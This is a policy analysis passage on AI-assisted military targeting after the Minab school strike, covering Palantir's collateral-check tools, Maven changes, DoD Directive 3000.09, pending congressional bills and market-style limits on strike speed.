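Palantir also sells a tool called the Collateral Concern Check. Staff choose a radius around a proposed target, and the software searches for schools, hospitals, homes and similar places inside it. It always checks the no-strike list, and users can add other sources, such as phone locations, aid workers' reports and pictures from social media. They can also require several checks at different stages.

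Users choose the sources and the radius, so the result depends on how thorough they want the search to be. The no-strike list can be out of date, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A search of that list alone might have missed the school in Minab, but one that included Iranian business listings, where Reuters found the school, would probably have found it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says targeting experts want something similar: software that automatically checks targets against services such as Google Maps and sends any discrepancy to a person.

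A more ambitious proposal, published in War on the Rocks, would have an AI act as a permanent opponent inside the targeting process, testing every recommendation for legal, ethical and strategic objections. However, according to the article, questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

The time this review takes depends on how many false alarms the software raises. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 80% of those but also 10% of the sound ones. Reviewers then get 135 flagged targets, including 40 wrong ones. At half an hour each, checking them takes about 68 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. Ten wrong targets remain among the 865 that the software didn't flag, so staff would still have to check some of those. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones for these tools.

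The effect of flagging a target also depends on what happens when nobody has time to examine it. If the target stays on the list, the flag is just another warning that operators can dismiss, but if the target is removed, a shortage of reviewers leads to fewer strikes instead of less careful ones.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public information about civilian activity, and Central Command has strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

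With these changes, Maven is supposed to warn staff about stale intelligence, which officials told Bloomberg some staff had already expected it to do. The changes do less to address CNN's account of what went wrong, in which commanders ignored existing warnings. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether a flag now blocks a strike or only appears on a screen.

Pentagon officials also acknowledge that Maven can't correct the authoritative databases it draws on, so an error may reappear on the next target list unless a person fixes the record. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still feared that outdated intelligence would cause deadly mistakes. Better warnings may also make staff less careful about targets that have no warning. The Pentagon could test for this by adding targets with known errors to the review and counting how many get through, much as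 airports test baggage screeners with false images of weapons.

Brian Hudson argues in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon needs a binding rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule resembles a trading halt. Commanders would be unlikely to agree to a pause in all strikes, because it would give Iran time to fire missiles. A pause limited to the kind of target involved in the harm is more practical. After Minab, Central Command could have stopped attacking buildings with unverified records while it continued to hunt missile launchers.

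### Current policy and the bills in Congress

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must stay within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from its operator before continuing. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too sudden for a person to respond to in time.

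The directive is a policy on weapons, whereas Maven is software that advises people. Section 1524 of the House defence bill would close much of this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the revised directive would cover AI used for planning operations, developing targets and choosing weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He pointed out that planners with different expertise check one another as they work, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI has weighed the same considerations.

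The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more detailed. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, step in and end its use of force. The system would need a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A central repository would collect failures and near misses. The bill would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the office the bill relies on for realistic testing.

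Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares these bills with the separate proposals they draw on. The Senate bill would sort systems into two tiers by the danger they pose to American personnel and civilians, and set a level of human judgement for each tier. It would also require training in how to question and override an AI's output. Senator Adam Schiff's separate proposal would make one named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain outputs to a person for extra review.

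The proposals require human judgement, but none specifies how much time or information a person needs to exercise it. A trained officer who was able to refuse could approve hundreds of targets in an hour and still comply with most of the proposals.

Even these rules may not become law. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and the chamber had not returned to the bill by mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Committee staff were negotiating a joint version, which Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported was still in progress in late November. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again. The Straits Times reports that the Senate's draft, like the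 House's, would force the release of the Minab inquiry.

### Whether saved time goes into checking

Commanders can use the time that software saves to strike more targets or to consider each one more carefully. War on the Rocks favours using AI to improve oversight, for instance by finding relevant precedents or warning that a strike would offend an ally. At 1,000 strikes a day, the average gap between strikes is about 86 seconds, which War on the Rocks treats as the time available for each decision. But people can review different targets at the same time, so 100 reviewers on duty around the clock could give each target 144 minutes of one person's attention.

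In a July 2026 study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look for other military work that AI could speed up. They examine the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes and the supply of ammunition to artillery. They want AI to plan ammunition deliveries as well because faster targeting makes guns run out of shells sooner. In both cases they expect the work to need less time and fewer people, with no loss of quality or human judgement. They don't propose using the time saved for longer deliberation.

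The reforms Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose could still help with accuracy. If planning took 48 hours instead of 72, staff could start a day later with intelligence a day fresher, which helps with moving targets. It wouldn't help with a building whose record is ten years old, and there planners would do better to keep the 72 hours and spend the extra day on vetting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also find that the hardest part is getting access to data that units keep in slides and separate spreadsheets. Connecting those files would make checks easier too, since the note that identified the school in Minab was in a system that target planners didn't see.

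A shortage of shells limits how many targets artillery can hit. When the shortage ends, the people who review targets come under more pressure.

Little evidence so far suggests that armed forces choose the extra checking. Shabibi's investigation for Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (2026), found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Airwars recorded 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Recorded civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. These figures show that better software did not by itself make US forces more restrained, but they can't isolate Maven's effect because the United States had also loosened its targeting rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes.

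Deptula thinks careful civilian-harm checks would be out of place in a war with China, because there might be tens of thousands of targets a day and the important ones would be far from civilians. A defence official answered in the same article that speed raises the risk to civilians, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. Deptula's argument is reasonable for an invasion fleet at sea, where nobody needs to check for nearby schools, but weaker for ports, railways and headquarters in cities.

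People can also have more time to decide than they think. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot, was protecting an army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed Cantwell to bomb the buildings. Cantwell and another pilot saw that the fire was doing little damage and held off, because bombs would have destroyed neighbouring buildings. A gunship better suited to the task arrived 15 minutes later.

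A headquarters could set a minimum review time for targets that can't move. If it requires 15 minutes per target and has 20 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, it can approve at most 640 targets a day unless it adds reviewers. Reviewers could get around the rule by leaving a file open while they did something else, so the headquarters would also have to test whether they were catching mistakes.

### What carries over from markets to war

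| In markets | Closest counterpart in targeting | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Batch auction | None | Needs an authority over both sides |
| Speed bump | Minimum review time for fixed targets | Staff can wait without checking |
| Price band | Limits on where and when a weapon may fire | An enemy may learn and exploit them |
| Trading halt | Pause in one class of strikes after a serious error | The enemy keeps fighting |
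| Limits on orders and losses | Expiry dates, and a cap on strikes per reviewer | Commanders may grant themselves exceptions |
| Cancelling all orders | Recalling aircraft or aborting missiles in flight | Does nothing about weapons that have already hit |

An exchange can hold an auction or pause trading because every trader has to use its computer. Nobody has that kind of control over two countries at war. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, after Russia objected. According to Banner and Backbone, more than 100 states had wanted one, but the United States and Israel were also opposed. The definition under discussion covered weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so a treaty would probably not have applied to Maven.

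Rivals can sometimes agree on a narrow limit. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents said that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A promise about ordinary targeting would be much harder to verify, because neither side can inspect the other's approval software.

An armed force can slow its targeting decisions without the enemy's agreement when the two aren't racing to act first. A trading firm that waits a millisecond can lose the trade to a rival, but no one else is competing to strike an Iranian building first.

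Limits set in advance also work when only one side adopts them, and they take no time during the fight. They need more care in war than in trading, because stopping automatically is not always safe. Investors can wait out a pause in trading, but a missile crew may die if its battery is blocked from firing at a real missile. The best limits are therefore checks that software can finish before the danger begins. The Iranian unit that shot down Flight 752 had moved without realigning its direction system. If its launcher could not have been armed until the crew confirmed the alignment, the check would have taken a few minutes that morning, hours before the airliner took off.
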